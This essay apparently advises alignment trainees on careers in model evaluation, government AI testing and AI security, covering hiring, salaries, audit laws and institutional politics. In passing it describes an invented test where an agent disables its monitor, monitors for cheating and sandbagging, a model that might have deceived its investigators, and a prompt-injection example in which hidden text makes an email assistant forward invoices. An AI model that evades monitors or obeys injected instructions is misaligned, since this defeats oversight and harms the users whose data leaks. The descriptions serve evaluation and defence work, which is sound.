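These figures assume that the runs are independent, which is rarely strictly true. If the team repeats each of ten tasks thirty times and gets 300 clean runs, but the model always does the same thing on a given task, the team has only ten independent observations. Ten clean results show only that the model misbehaves on fewer than about 26% of such tasks. Someone has to notice this before the team books the computing time.

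Comparing models requires similar care. If last year's model had disabled the monitor in nine runs out of 60, the new one would seem three times safer. But two models with the same true rate would differ by at least that much about one time in eight.

Trainees with a degree in physics or statistics will find none of this hard. Others may have had little reason to learn it, since ARENA has no week on statistics and many alignment papers aim only to show that a model can do something, for which three failures in 60 are enough. Testers more often have to say how frequently something happens, or that it almost never does. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, complained that many evaluations don't even measure how much a model's responses to prompts vary.

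Some evaluations also require experiments on people. In a METR study from early 2025, 16 experienced programmers did 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19% longer with AI, although they had expected to be 24% faster. When METR repeated the study with newer tools, some programmers declined to take part or withheld tasks because they expected AI to speed up that work. The raw results therefore probably understated how much AI helped. Economists and medical researchers routinely deal with this kind of selection, which has little to do with what an alignment course teaches.

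### Writing the report

The fellowships' emphasis on papers partly prepares fellows for the last stage. A fellow has several months, often chooses the question, and can drop an experiment that isn't working. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that outside evaluators have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. They have to finish the evaluation whatever happens, and may also need to agree on redactions with the developer.

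The readers are different too. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* lists writing up results for company documents, regulators and social media among a tester's duties. An official who reads that the agent disabled the monitor in 5% of runs will remember the 5%, so the tester has to fit the range and the 20 suspicious runs into the same short paragraph without making the result sound meaningless.

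One evaluation is usually a small part of such a report. To assess what AI agents inside companies could do, METR used six sets of benchmark tasks, eight open-ended challenges, information from the companies and public evidence. Combining these takes judgment, and junior staff probably learn to do it mostly by watching others.

### The parts AI agents already do

Evaluators use AI throughout this process. METR has automated monitors that look for cheating and deliberate underperformance. It has also considered sampling models' behaviour with Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic in which one model probes another. Apollo wants to automate substantial parts of the work, including thinking up, generating and running evaluations, and analysing the results.

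Building environments looks especially easy to hand over to AI agents. In its assessment of February and March 2026, METR found that agents could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check. They were weaker at strategic judgment and at anticipating an adversary, which both matter in designing a test that a model can't game. Models have improved since then, but the full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

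A team that relies on AI to check AI has to decide how far to trust it. METR's experiments with monitors found that detection depends on how strong the monitoring model is compared with the agent it watches. A weak monitor misses things, and a strong one may share the faults of the model under test. METR faced this problem when it investigated a hacking incident that involved OpenAI's agents and the AI platform Hugging Face. Ottenheimer (2026), a fierce critic of METR, writes in *METR DFIR Role* that METR analysed the incident with help from an OpenAI model that had taken part in it, and that the investigators acknowledged the model could have deceived them.

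Current models can write an agent in Inspect in minutes, so that skill is becoming less valuable for trainees than knowing when the resulting evaluation measures the wrong thing. Alignment training teaches some of this judgment, but so does experience, which employers can ask for directly.

### What evaluators hire for

METR's job adverts show that much of the work is engineering. In June it was hiring mainly for its evaluation execution team, which it said relied much more on research execution and software engineering than on research science. Candidates had to be strong engineers who worked fast and paid close attention to detail. Fellowships spend much of their time developing research taste and writing ability, but METR listed these only as "nice to have".

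METR's other adverts from 2026 include METR's *Platform Engineer, Application Security* and the cyberforensics post that Ottenheimer criticises.

| Job at METR | Advertised salary | What the job mainly needs |
|---|---|---|
| Research | $250,000–$450,000 | Research judgment, experiments, writing papers |
| Evaluation execution | $286,000–$503,000 | Software engineering, speed, attention to detail |
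| Cloud infrastructure | $286,000–$429,000 | Eight years or more with cloud systems |
| Application security | $328,000–$579,000 | Security engineering |
| Cyberforensics | $402,000–$579,000 | Investigating intrusions |

Alignment training prepares people least for the security jobs, which pay the most. The research job fits a strong fellow well, but it is the one where the fellow competes with people who have doctorates.

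Neither METR nor Apollo Research hires mainly on credentials. METR judges researchers primarily through work tests, and its *Careers* page describes a process that can include a coding screen, take-home tests, interviews and a paid trial of about two days in the office. Apollo doesn't require a formal background or industry experience and welcomes self-taught candidates, although its *Research Scientist / Engineer* listing was marked mid-level and senior. The hiring process in its *Research Scientist/Engineer (Science of Scheming)* listing includes a take-home test of about two and a half hours and three technical interviews that resemble the job.

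Apollo Research's hiring process for evaluations engineers favours people who have practised running evaluations. Apollo doesn't set general coding puzzles, and it suggests that applicants prepare by running existing evaluations in Inspect, much as ARENA's participants do around their fourth week. Inspect is free, however, and an engineer from a bank could do the same in a few weekends, so trainees' head start may be short.

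A trainee who programs well and has built an evaluation could probably be useful to an independent evaluator within weeks. A trainee who spent a fellowship on theory, or whose code no one else has used, may need a year of engineering practice first.

### Small employers with money to grow

Independent evaluation organizations are small. METR had 35 staff in August 2026, and Apollo was listed as having between 21 and 100. UK AISI is larger than METR, but not all of its technical staff test models.

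METR has money to grow. In August it reported about $71 million in funding commitments from the previous six months. If a new employee costs $600,000 a year in pay, computing and overheads (a guess), those commitments would pay for another 35 people for more than three years. Barnes told Business Insider that she would like the team to be many times larger and that a shortage of talent, not money, was holding it back. 金融界 covered the interview in Chinese in *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). METR has also offered $21,000 for referring a successful candidate, according to its *(Senior) Research Engineer / Research Scientist*.

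Trainees rejected by other employers may not get into METR either. Between March and June it hired researchers from top PhD programmes and gave permanent jobs to some of its strongest infrastructure contractors, so contract work may be a realistic way in. UK AISI's autumn vacancies were no easier for beginners. Four of its eight listings only invited expressions of interest, and three of the other four had "senior" or "lead" in the title.

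METR is much smaller than Anthropic, which employs thousands, and this suggests that one more competent tester could make a noticeable difference. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is far too small for what people expect of it and doubts that it has even a handful of people working directly on evaluations. That estimate is too low, as METR lists at least 25 technical staff and Kinniment and colleagues' update alone had eleven contributors.

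### Audits in Illinois from 2028

New laws could greatly increase demand. From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year if they have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Auditors must have demonstrated competence in the safety of such models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), neither California nor New York requires independent audits.

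The work may not look much like testing, though. A developer publishes a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and the auditor checks that the company has followed it. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes this as confirming compliance with a company's own standards. If the plan includes a test of whether models can disable a monitor, the auditor has to establish that someone ran the test and acted on the result as promised. The audit report must also cover internal controls and governance, and a lead auditor must sign it. Accountants and compliance specialists already do this kind of work. They would need help from people who understand the tests, but perhaps only one or two per audit.

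The number of jobs may be modest as well. If ten developers qualified and each audit took five people four months, the audits would need about 17 full-time staff. Massachusetts was considering a much stronger law in November. It would add independent evaluations of catastrophic risk roughly every four months (Irwin, 2026, *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*). If each evaluation took eight people three months at each of the ten developers, the evaluations would need another 60 staff, nearly twice as many people as METR employs. The assumptions are invented, but the comparison shows why a trainee should care more about what an audit law requires than about whether one exists.

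Irwin reports that too few people have the right skills for a regime like the one in Massachusetts, and that training them may take longer than many expect. METR concedes that evaluators don't yet run tests with the scale, speed and reliability that a formal role in regulation would need. It is recruiting people to run evaluations partly to meet that standard.

Established evaluators may not get all of this work. Booz Allen and other contractors already test AI systems for clients, and Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing safety groups too close to the leading companies. Critics have singled out people at METR for their ties to effective altruism. Some AI safety employers screen applicants for familiarity with that community, so the same background could help a trainee get hired by one auditor and count against them at another. Shares in an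 AI company could also be a problem if auditors apply the Illinois rule on financial interests to individual staff. A trainee straight from a fellowship is less likely to own such shares than someone leaving Anthropic.

In November, two members of Congress, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, were drafting a federal bill that would account for the shortage of independent auditors. Jacobs told Irwin that the government would do some of the auditing itself until there are enough of them.

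## How much carries over to government

The technical part of a government testing job is close to the work at METR or Apollo. Government testers deal with the same crashed servers and suspicious models, so a trainee who would be useful to an independent evaluator could probably run tests for a government too. But a government tester also has to get the results to someone with the authority to act on them, which is a separate skill. Governments also restrict who can apply and where employees can live, and they usually pay less.

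### From a test result to a decision

In the invented evaluation, an AI agent switched off its monitor in 3 of 60 runs although nobody had told it to. Suppose a technical official at CAISSI finds the report convincing. CAISSI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISSI works with developers through voluntary agreements, so the official can't make the developer fix anything and has to find another part of the government that can act.

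| Office | What it could do about the finding |
|---|---|
| CAISSI | Repeat the test, if the developer agrees |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Look for the same ability in its classified tests of hacking skills |
| Office of Management and Budget | Change the conditions on which federal agencies buy or use the model |
| Senate Commerce Committee | Hold a hearing, or write a rule into a bill |
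| Bureau of Industry and Security | Probably nothing, since its main role in AI is export controls on chips |

The Office of Management and Budget is probably the best choice for a newcomer. It has already shaped how federal agencies buy and use AI, and adding a condition to a government contract doesn't require a new law. A newcomer might think of the Bureau of Industry and Security first because it is in the same department as CAISI.

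In 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*, institutional knowledge includes knowing which agency does what, who the important staff are, how a bill or rule comes about, and what is politically possible at the moment. ARENA's syllabus doesn't cover any of this. Like the managers MATS interviewed, 80,000 Hours thinks people learn much of it on the job, but it also says that some grounding beforehand helps a newcomer earn trust and avoid mistakes.

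A trainee could probably learn the outline in a few weeks of reading, but getting to know the right person at the Office of Management and Budget takes longer. Senior officials don't have time to study every subject they deal with, so they rely on people they already trust and often settle things in informal conversations. 80,000 Hours suggests that someone breaking into a new part of Washington may need 20 or 30 introductory chats over coffee. It also warns that status and networking matter there as well as merit. People who find that draining may be happier in technical governance or research.

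The official then has to write a memo to the budget office. The evaluator's report ends with a finding, but the memo's reader wants to know what to do. The official might recommend that no agency let this model change the agency's computer systems unless a person approves each change. The official would also need to explain what this would cost and what evidence would justify lifting the restriction. A fellow who has written a paper has practised explaining an experiment to people who might repeat it, but has probably never had to recommend anything to a reader who won't repeat the experiment.

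NIST listed explaining complex AI concepts to non-technical audiences among the duties of a technical post it advertised in December 2025. Fellows can practise this by turning a paper they have already written into a one-page memo and asking a friend outside the field what the memo recommends.

### Settling for less

The budget office might agree to the restriction for new contracts but not for existing ones, which cover most of the model's use. The technical official then has to decide whether to take the offer or hold out for more and perhaps get nothing.

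Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, faced a similar choice over CAISSI's budget. In January 2026 he announced a plan to put the centre into law, according to MeriTalk, and in June the House Science Committee unanimously approved the bill, which would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called this "insufficient" and proposed $100 million instead, then withdrew the proposal, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The committee's chairman also wanted a higher figure, but didn't want the funding question to endanger the bill. Obernolte also proposed removing a cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire, but withdrew that too.

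The centre's budget could stay the same even if the bill passes, though someone new to Congress might conclude from that vote that it was about to double. A committee vote is an early step, and an authorisation only permits spending. Congress supplies the money through a separate appropriation, which was at most $10 million for 2026.

Accepting part of a proposal isn't always wise. 80,000 Hours cites the US opioid laws of 2016 and 2018, which dealt mainly with prescriptions. Deaths kept rising through 2022 because illegally made fentanyl had become the main threat. An AI rule could fail in the same way if it covers the danger found in last year's tests after a different one has become more serious. A technical person may be the only one who notices this, which is a good reason to include one. They must also be willing to raise the problem with colleagues who have spent months getting the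 rule agreed.

Government colleagues mostly won't regard AI safety as their priority. CAISI's official duties include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, so a trainee who admires the EU's AI Act could work for an institution that lobbies against parts of it. 80,000 Hours considers the risk of accidentally doing harm higher in government than in most other governance jobs, partly because government policies are hard to reverse. An official can also give people the false impression that somebody is managing a risk.

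### Who can apply, and what they earn

In February 2026, NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026) offered $121,785 to $197,200 a year for a job testing American and foreign models, building the software for those tests and briefing officials. METR's pay range for researchers starts $52,800 above the top of that range. Someone who moved from the government to METR could therefore get a large pay rise while doing much the same work.

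NIST required at least 52 weeks of relevant work equivalent to GS-12, a mid-career federal grade. Applicants couldn't use their education to qualify, but unpaid work counted. NIST defined relevant work as technical AI research or building software, with an understanding of machine learning or software engineering and contributions to team projects. Many fellowship projects fit that description fairly well. A fellow who stayed at MATS for one of the longer extensions might have 52 weeks of such work, while ARENA provides only four or five weeks. NIST would still have to agree that the fellow had been working at a mid-career level.

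NIST read only the first two pages of a résumé, which is a problem for anyone used to an academic CV. Applicants also had to certify that they had answered any written questions without help from AI.

Other conditions matter more to people thinking of leaving another job:

- New employees might have to serve a trial year. At the end of it their employment stops unless they get written certification that keeping them advances the public interest.
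- The agency could extend the appointment to four years without a new competition.
- Staff must pass a drug test and disclose their finances every year.

Citizenship rules exclude many more people. CAISI employs only US citizens and requires them to work in person in Washington or San Francisco, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISI*. Britain's civil service is more open. It generally accepts Irish citizens, and Commonwealth citizens with the right to work in the UK, though it reserves some posts for UK nationals. All the jobs UK AISI advertised in October 2026 were in London, so neither institute offers much to a trainee who wants to work remotely.

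Security clearances are a further barrier. CAISI, as the centre was then called, required applicants for one cyber job to hold a current top-secret clearance. People normally get a clearance through an employer that sponsors them, so hardly anyone could apply for that job straight from a fellowship. For jobs that don't require a clearance to apply, 80,000 Hours warns that getting one can take many months. Current use of illegal drugs generally disqualifies an applicant, including marijuana use in states that have legalised it.

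Many policy jobs also depend on party. Congressional offices nearly always hire from their own party, and the White House fills its political posts in much the same way. A donation to one party can exclude someone from many jobs with the other. Career civil servants keep their jobs when the administration changes, but 80,000 Hours generally advises against a low-level civil service job as a first step into AI policy because promotion is slow. Slow promotion is a good reason not to take an unrelated junior post in the hope of moving to AI later, but it matters less for technical jobs at a testing institute, where a junior employee can do useful work immediately.

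### UK AISI

UK AISI placed more than half of the public-sector adverts in the job-board data, and its adverts differed a good deal from those of other public bodies.

| Skill required | UK AISI (215 adverts) | Other public bodies (171 adverts) |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 54.4% | 40.4% |
| Policy | 39.1% | 74.9% |
| Software engineering | 33.0% | 11.7% |
| Both research and software engineering | 20.9% | 8.8% |
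| Both research and policy | 12.6% | 22.8% |

Alignment fellowships mostly teach research and software engineering. Between March 2023 and March 2026, UK AISI advertised 45 jobs that required both, while all other public bodies on the job board combined advertised 15. Elsewhere in the public sector, a trainee's research experience may help, but most employers will also want policy skills.

UK AISI's budget is roughly $80 million a year, about eight times CAISI's. That is enough to pay for computing as well as technical staff.

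One of the institute's team leads called hiring "our bottleneck" in September 2026, but a month later its careers page had only eight entries, four of them invitations to express interest. The institute has posted about six adverts a month (215 over three years), so a list of eight isn't a sign that recruitment has stopped. Expressions of interest also let it approach strong candidates before it has defined a job. The four invitations covered a possible research director, the core technology team, the cyber and autonomous systems team, and technical work on controlling AI agents and investigating what they have done.

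Since the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) finds good junior people easier to hire than senior ones, the bottleneck is probably a shortage of people who can lead a team. A trainee can do little to ease that shortage for several years. Of the four ordinary vacancies that AISI listed in October, only one had neither "senior" nor "lead" in its title, a job for a research engineer or scientist on the alignment red team, which attacks systems to find their faults. The job suits an alignment fellow very well, so many other fellows have probably applied.

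### CAISSI

The American centre appeared to be growing at the start of the year. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, published in December 2025, invited software engineers, AI researchers, biologists and measurement specialists to get in touch. It offered federal jobs, guest research posts and collaborations with nonprofits. NIST filled the February job under a special authority for occupations in which it has "a severe shortage of candidates".

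By 30 September 2026 all six of the centre's teams (agent security, applied systems, chemistry and biology, cyber, frontier assessment and partnerships) had stopped hiring. The only route still open was a research associateship with the applied systems team, through a National Academies programme mainly for people with doctorates. The programme takes applications in February and August, so an American trainee who spent the spring preparing for a job at the centre would have had nothing to apply for in the autumn.

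NIST doesn't give a reason, but the budget alone would keep the centre small. If each employee costs $250,000 a year with overheads (a guess), the centre's annual budget of $10 million pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for running the models. METR's funding commitments from six months of this year were about seven times that budget.

The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, an alignment researcher known for work on how people might supervise models more capable than they are. Burns had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) relays a *Washington Post* report that Burns started on a Monday and the White House forced Burns out that Thursday because of the connection with Anthropic. The company was in a bitter dispute with the administration after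 it refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology and the Secretary of War declared it a supply-chain risk.

Nimitz Tech's *Weekly 04-27-2026* (2026) adds that officials were concerned about a lack of internal vetting, while SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* mentions only the ties to Anthropic. The Commerce Department publicly explained that it had decided to move in a different direction, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026).

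Burns was about as well qualified in alignment as a candidate could be, but this evidently didn't help. 80,000 Hours recommends working at an AI company as one way to show the government that you understand AI, but the same job can count against an applicant if the company falls out with the White House. A director attracts far more political attention than a junior tester, so the episode shouldn't deter trainees from applying for technical posts. It does make a fellowship with Anthropic mentors a slightly riskier credential for government jobs than it might seem to people in Berkeley.

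The next director, Chris Fall, was a career science administrator who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and spent three years at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reports that Fall resigned in July after three months. A department official said everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was temporary, although the department's April announcement, as Mitchell quoted it, had simply called Fall the next director. NIST's head, Arvind Raman, took over as acting director. Officials expected to name a permanent successor within weeks but still hadn't by early November.

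New staff had reason to feel insecure even before this. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported in February that all of NIST's probationary employees expected to lose their jobs imminently. Probationary staff are mostly recent hires, so a trainee who had just left a fellowship for the institute would have been among those most at risk. The institute itself survived under a new name.

### Work that nobody outside can read

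In June 2026 the administration told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while it carried out a new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the *Wall Street Journal*'s reporting, describes a fight inside the White House over who reviews the most powerful models and how much the public learns.

The order directed the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. In the *CAISI Letter* (2026), the Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let the centre keep working alongside those agencies and keep publishing as far as possible. He supported giving the NSA a role, but argued that outside researchers learn from published tests and that the centre's reports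 on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe products.

The pause doesn't seem to have been total. NIST's page for the centre lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released a week after the *Journal*'s story. Either the pause didn't cover Chinese models or somebody made an exception. Scale AI, rather than the centre, published the chemistry questions they developed together, so working with an outside partner may be another way to make results public.

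For a trainee, this is partly a career problem. Someone who spends two years on unpublished tests may do excellent work and still have no papers to show a research employer. That could make it hard to return to research, which weakens the case for trying government for a year or two before deciding. A trainee with an offer should ask what previous employees have published since June and who has to approve a report.

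Classified testing also limits who can do the work. CAISI's mission is to lead unclassified evaluations, which a citizen without a clearance can join. If more of the important tests move to the NSA, an alignment trainee's technical skills will be just as useful, but the trainee may have to wait many months for a clearance before working on those tests.

### Closer to the White House

In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), a White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be nearer to where AI decisions are made. Two former officials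 described a looser arrangement. They told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Supporters think this could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. More prominence is plausible. A warning about a model is useful only if it arrives before the decision, and an official who works near the decision-makers can deliver one faster than an official in another department. Someone who took a government job to influence decisions, as Irving did in Britain, might well prefer the new arrangement.

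A well-placed official is less likely to get the centre more money. The official can ask for more in the president's budget, but Congress makes the appropriation, and the centre's most visible champion so far has been a member of the House. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, but a company has its own reasons for wanting a particular body to test its models, so its endorsement is weak evidence of the centre's independence.

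Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. The Associated Press story doesn't report a case of this, but an informal reporting line would make such interference harder to detect, because outsiders couldn't easily find out who had decided to hold a result back. Testers who joined to give ministers and the public an honest account of the risks would have to trust superiors they may never meet.

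Influence that depends on particular people can also end suddenly when those people are replaced. *White House fires cyber director in wake of outages, sources say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 20 November that the White House was replacing Cairncross with the Pentagon's chief information officer. That was less than six weeks after the news that the centre's officials would report to Cairncross. In October the president had also put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of coordinating AI policy. A junior tester's daily work might hardly change with each reshuffle, but the people who had learned to trust that tester's memos might no longer be there.

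### Fellowships, contractors and other governments

Policy fellowships avoid some of these obstacles by placing someone in a government office for a fixed period, with training and pay, so the office can take on a newcomer at little cost. The Horizon Institute for Public Service places people with knowledge of emerging technology in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. TechCongress places technologists with members of Congress and congressional committees. 80,000 Hours considers fellowships among the best entry routes because they combine experience, mentoring and contacts. Some fellowships accept recent graduates, but many require an advanced degree.

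80,000 Hours gives no figures for how many fellows stay in government. A 
percentage alone wouldn't show much about the effect of the placements, since the fellows might have found government jobs anyway. A scheme could learn more by comparing its fellows, two years later, with applicants who narrowly missed a place. If far more of the fellows were working in government, the placement probably made the difference.

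Outside funding for such placements can become a political issue. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) criticised a senior Biden adviser who used a little-known law to hire staff. The adviser and the staff had ties to a nonprofit whose funders included a major investor in Anthropic, and some people called this a conflict of interest. The story doesn't show that anyone was unqualified. Still, a fellow whose stipend comes from an AI safety funder can expect opponents to ask about it.

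The government has its own recruitment scheme, the United States Tech Force. The June executive order, which CNAS (2026) reproduces, required the federal personnel office to expand the scheme's hiring of cybersecurity specialists within 60 days. This is more useful to trainees with security experience than to those who have spent a year on interpretability.

Contractors such as RAND do research for federal agencies, and people often move between them and the government. Think tanks accept many non-citizens, and some congressional offices can hire people with green cards. State governments, which trainees may overlook, move faster than Washington, and fewer people compete for their jobs. But Congress could override some of their work. Obernolte and a Democratic colleague, Lori Trahan, have drafted a plan that would put CAISSI, the federal centre, into law and displace many state AI laws. If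 it passed, trainees hired to enforce those state laws could lose their jobs.

Europeans can work for a body with more legal power, the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for the most capable models and can demand information from their developers. EU institutions normally hire only citizens of member states. Singapore's AI safety institute is at Nanyang Technological University, so a technical job there may feel much more like academic research than like working for a ministry.

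## How much carries over to AI security

Security is the skill that AI companies advertise for most often, so trainees whom research employers turn down may see it as an obvious choice. How much their alignment training helps depends on which of three kinds of security work they do, since the daily work differs a lot. The training prepares them well for much of the work of testing models and AI products for weaknesses, gives them about half of what they need to defend the rest of society against attackers who use AI, and helps little with protecting model weights and data centres from thieves.

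### Protecting weights and data centres

Suppose a model's weights take up two terabytes, and a thief controls a server inside the company that can send out 50 gigabytes a day unnoticed. The thief has the whole model in 40 days. If engineers cap the server's outgoing traffic at one gigabyte a day, the theft takes 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, and by then the model is obsolete.

An alignment trainee might usefully point out that a thief can often compress a model to a quarter of its size with little loss of ability, which cuts the time to 500 days. But someone else has to enforce the cap on thousands of machines without stopping the researchers' work. They also have to find other ways the model could get out, such as a forgotten backup system or an employee who copies files to a personal account.

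OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Infrastructure Security* describes this sort of job. The engineer encrypts saved copies of models, isolates networks, manages passwords and keys, and gives each machine an identity that other machines can check. OpenAI wants people who have already secured cloud platforms and data centres, and it pays them $266,000 to $445,000 plus shares. It wanted at least ten years' experience for its *Hardware Security Engineer* job (2025). There are similar jobs outside the big companies, such as one the Effective Altruism website lists at Security Level 5, which designs data centres to withstand attacks by states.

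Anthropic's *Security Labs Engineer* is probably the security job closest to research. The engineer runs experiments lasting about six months. One involves building a mock research environment under extreme isolation and measuring how much the isolation slows researchers down. Another involves testing whether Anthropic's researchers could work without any direct access to the raw weights. A MATS fellow would recognise the process of refining a hypothesis, running a pilot and writing up the result even if the idea fails. But Anthropic wants at least seven years of software or security engineering, and treats experience with machine-learning infrastructure as a bonus.

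MATS is a fellowship that trains newcomers, but it wants applicants to its *Systems Security* track to have "real depth in systems or security work". It prefers machine-learning expertise but doesn't require it. Strong candidates have come from company security teams, chip design, cryptography and government. In one project, fellows look for side channels (unintended ways for information to leak out of equipment) in data-centre hardware, from chips to cooling systems. MATS explicitly separates this track from work on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards.

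80,000 Hours' *AI security* explains why employers prefer security engineers who learn AI to AI researchers who learn security. A security engineer can learn the necessary AI alone or on the job, because most of it is conceptual. An AI researcher needs much longer to develop the habit of looking at a system as an attacker would. 80,000 Hours wrote the guide mainly to recruit security professionals, so it has some reason to flatter them, but the companies' job adverts support the guide's explanation.

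### Testing models and AI products

A tester attacks the model, or the product built on it, rather than the building it runs in. One common attack is prompt injection, which hides instructions in something the model will read. Suppose a company's AI assistant answers email. An attacker could send it a message with a line in white text on a white background, telling it to forward the last ten invoices to an outside address. If the assistant treats this as an instruction from its user, it sends the invoices. A tester tries hundreds of variations, counts how many work, and tries again after the developer adds a filter.

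OpenAI's *Red Team Specialist Cyber* describes a tester who looks for prompt injection and other ways to hijack agents, then recommends changes to the product and engineering teams. The tester also spends some time on OpenAI's bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. According to a copy of the UK AISI advert *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, the institute's misuse red team builds systems that attack models automatically, studies poisoned training data and publishes its research. UK AISI's *Misuse Red Team* advert gave 30 September as the application deadline.

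Much of this work resembles the evaluation work at METR or Apollo, so a trainee who can draw out abilities that a model doesn't readily show already has the main skill. UK AISI is recruiting for its alignment red team at every level from junior to principal, under the job listing *(Alignment) Research Engineer/Research Scientist*. Applicants need at least one substantial research project in AI safety, security or alignment that involved serious engineering and experiment design. Many MATS projects would probably qualify, but the one-week project at the end of ARENA would not.

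Some testing jobs need more. OpenAI's *Researcher Misalignment Research* role requires fluency in machine learning and a record of finding and exploiting weaknesses in systems. The cyber red team wants substantial depth in a field such as penetration testing, which means breaking into systems with the owner's permission. This experience matters because a trainee may get an agent to run a forbidden command and report a serious flaw, when an experienced tester would see that the command can't reach anything valuable.

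Job titles can also be misleading. OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Agent Security* builds the sandboxes that stop an agent from reaching the rest of a computer system, so a fellowship spent studying misbehaving agents is less relevant than the title suggests. OpenAI wants deep expertise in isolating software, along with network and cloud security, and lists familiarity with AI security as "nice-to-have".

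The security work that suits alignment trainees best, testing models for weaknesses, may be the least short of people. Abbey Chaver, who works for Coefficient Giving, considers it important but relatively well supplied with money and people. Chaver would rather see more people protect model weights, verify how others use computing power, and prepare for AI systems that act against their operators. Chaver calls the investigation behind this list relatively shallow, but employers' job adverts also suggest that infrastructure specialists are harder to find.

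Trainees have most to offer on the part of Chaver's list about preparing for AI systems that act against their operators. It includes rules for using AI workers that nobody fully trusts, and ways to detect copies of a model running without permission. Chaver thinks people outside AI safety are very unlikely to do this work. It belongs to AI control, as does the invented test of an agent and its monitor, and 80,000 Hours counts that field as security. A team needs an alignment trainee's knowledge of how a model might hide its intentions from a monitor as well as a security engineer's knowledge of how an intruder hides inside a network, so a trainee could start contributing while learning the rest from colleagues.

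### Defending everyone else

People who defend society against AI-assisted attacks try to find flaws in important software before attackers do. They also study how AI is changing those attacks and build AI tools for defenders. The Alan Turing Institute has set up a unit that develops AI-enabled attacks so that the British government knows what to expect. The unit's engineers build and run the systems this work requires.

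Anthropic also trains its models to do defensive security work. Staff in one post design environments where a model practises security tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. ARENA's week on reinforcement learning is relevant to this work. But Anthropic requires expertise in cybersecurity and accepts "interest or experience" in training safe models, so the post might best suit a cybersecurity expert who is curious about language models.

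UK AISI has been more open to different levels of experience, inviting people at every level of seniority to apply in *Cyber Security researcher*. But it hoped for applicants who were active in the security community and had built or measured tools that automate attacks. A trainee could build the environment and the scoring program for such a team, but someone else would have to judge whether the attack resembled what a real intruder would do.

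| Job | What the employer mainly wants | Fit with alignment training |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware security, OpenAI | 10 years or more in hardware security or design | Poor |
| Security Labs, Anthropic | 7 years or more in software or security engineering | Poor, although the experiments resemble research |
| Agent security, OpenAI | Software isolation, networks and cloud systems | Poor |
| Training models for defence, Anthropic | Cybersecurity expertise | Partial |
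| Cyber red team, OpenAI | Depth in a field such as cybersecurity | Partial |
| Alignment red team, UK AISI | One substantial safety, security or alignment project | Good |

### Should more people retrain?

The best-known case for security careers is Claire Zabel and Luke Muehlhauser's *Information security careers for GCR reduction* (2019), where GCR stands for global catastrophic risk. Both worked for the funder now called Coefficient Giving. They expected states to try to steal the most advanced AI. A theft could put it in the hands of someone reckless and make a race between developers more frantic. Even a developer with a comfortable lead would be less willing to spend months on safety checks if it feared that someone would steal the model in the meantime, so on this argument security gives alignment researchers more time.

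They also struggled to hire a full-time security expert to help the organisations they funded. They began looking in February 2018 and still had nobody more than a year later. Good candidates could earn six or seven figures in more prestigious jobs elsewhere. Zabel and Muehlhauser hoped that people who already cared about catastrophic risk would find the work more attractive and pay more attention to attacks by states. Those who never found such a job would still have a well-paid profession.

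In 2019, Zabel and Muehlhauser thought the field could use between three and 15 such people, and that it would more likely than not need over 25 within ten years. Chaver has since estimated that about 120 people have made significant contributions to securing AI infrastructure against existential risk, equivalent to 40 to 60 people working full-time. The two estimates don't measure quite the same thing, but the field seems to have grown at least as fast as Zabel and Muehlhauser expected.

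Later supporters of security careers have added that one more good person might help as much in security as in alignment. They also consider security easier to enter, because beginners can learn from the large security profession outside AI. This is an advantage for trainees without a supervisor, since alignment has few senior people to learn from.

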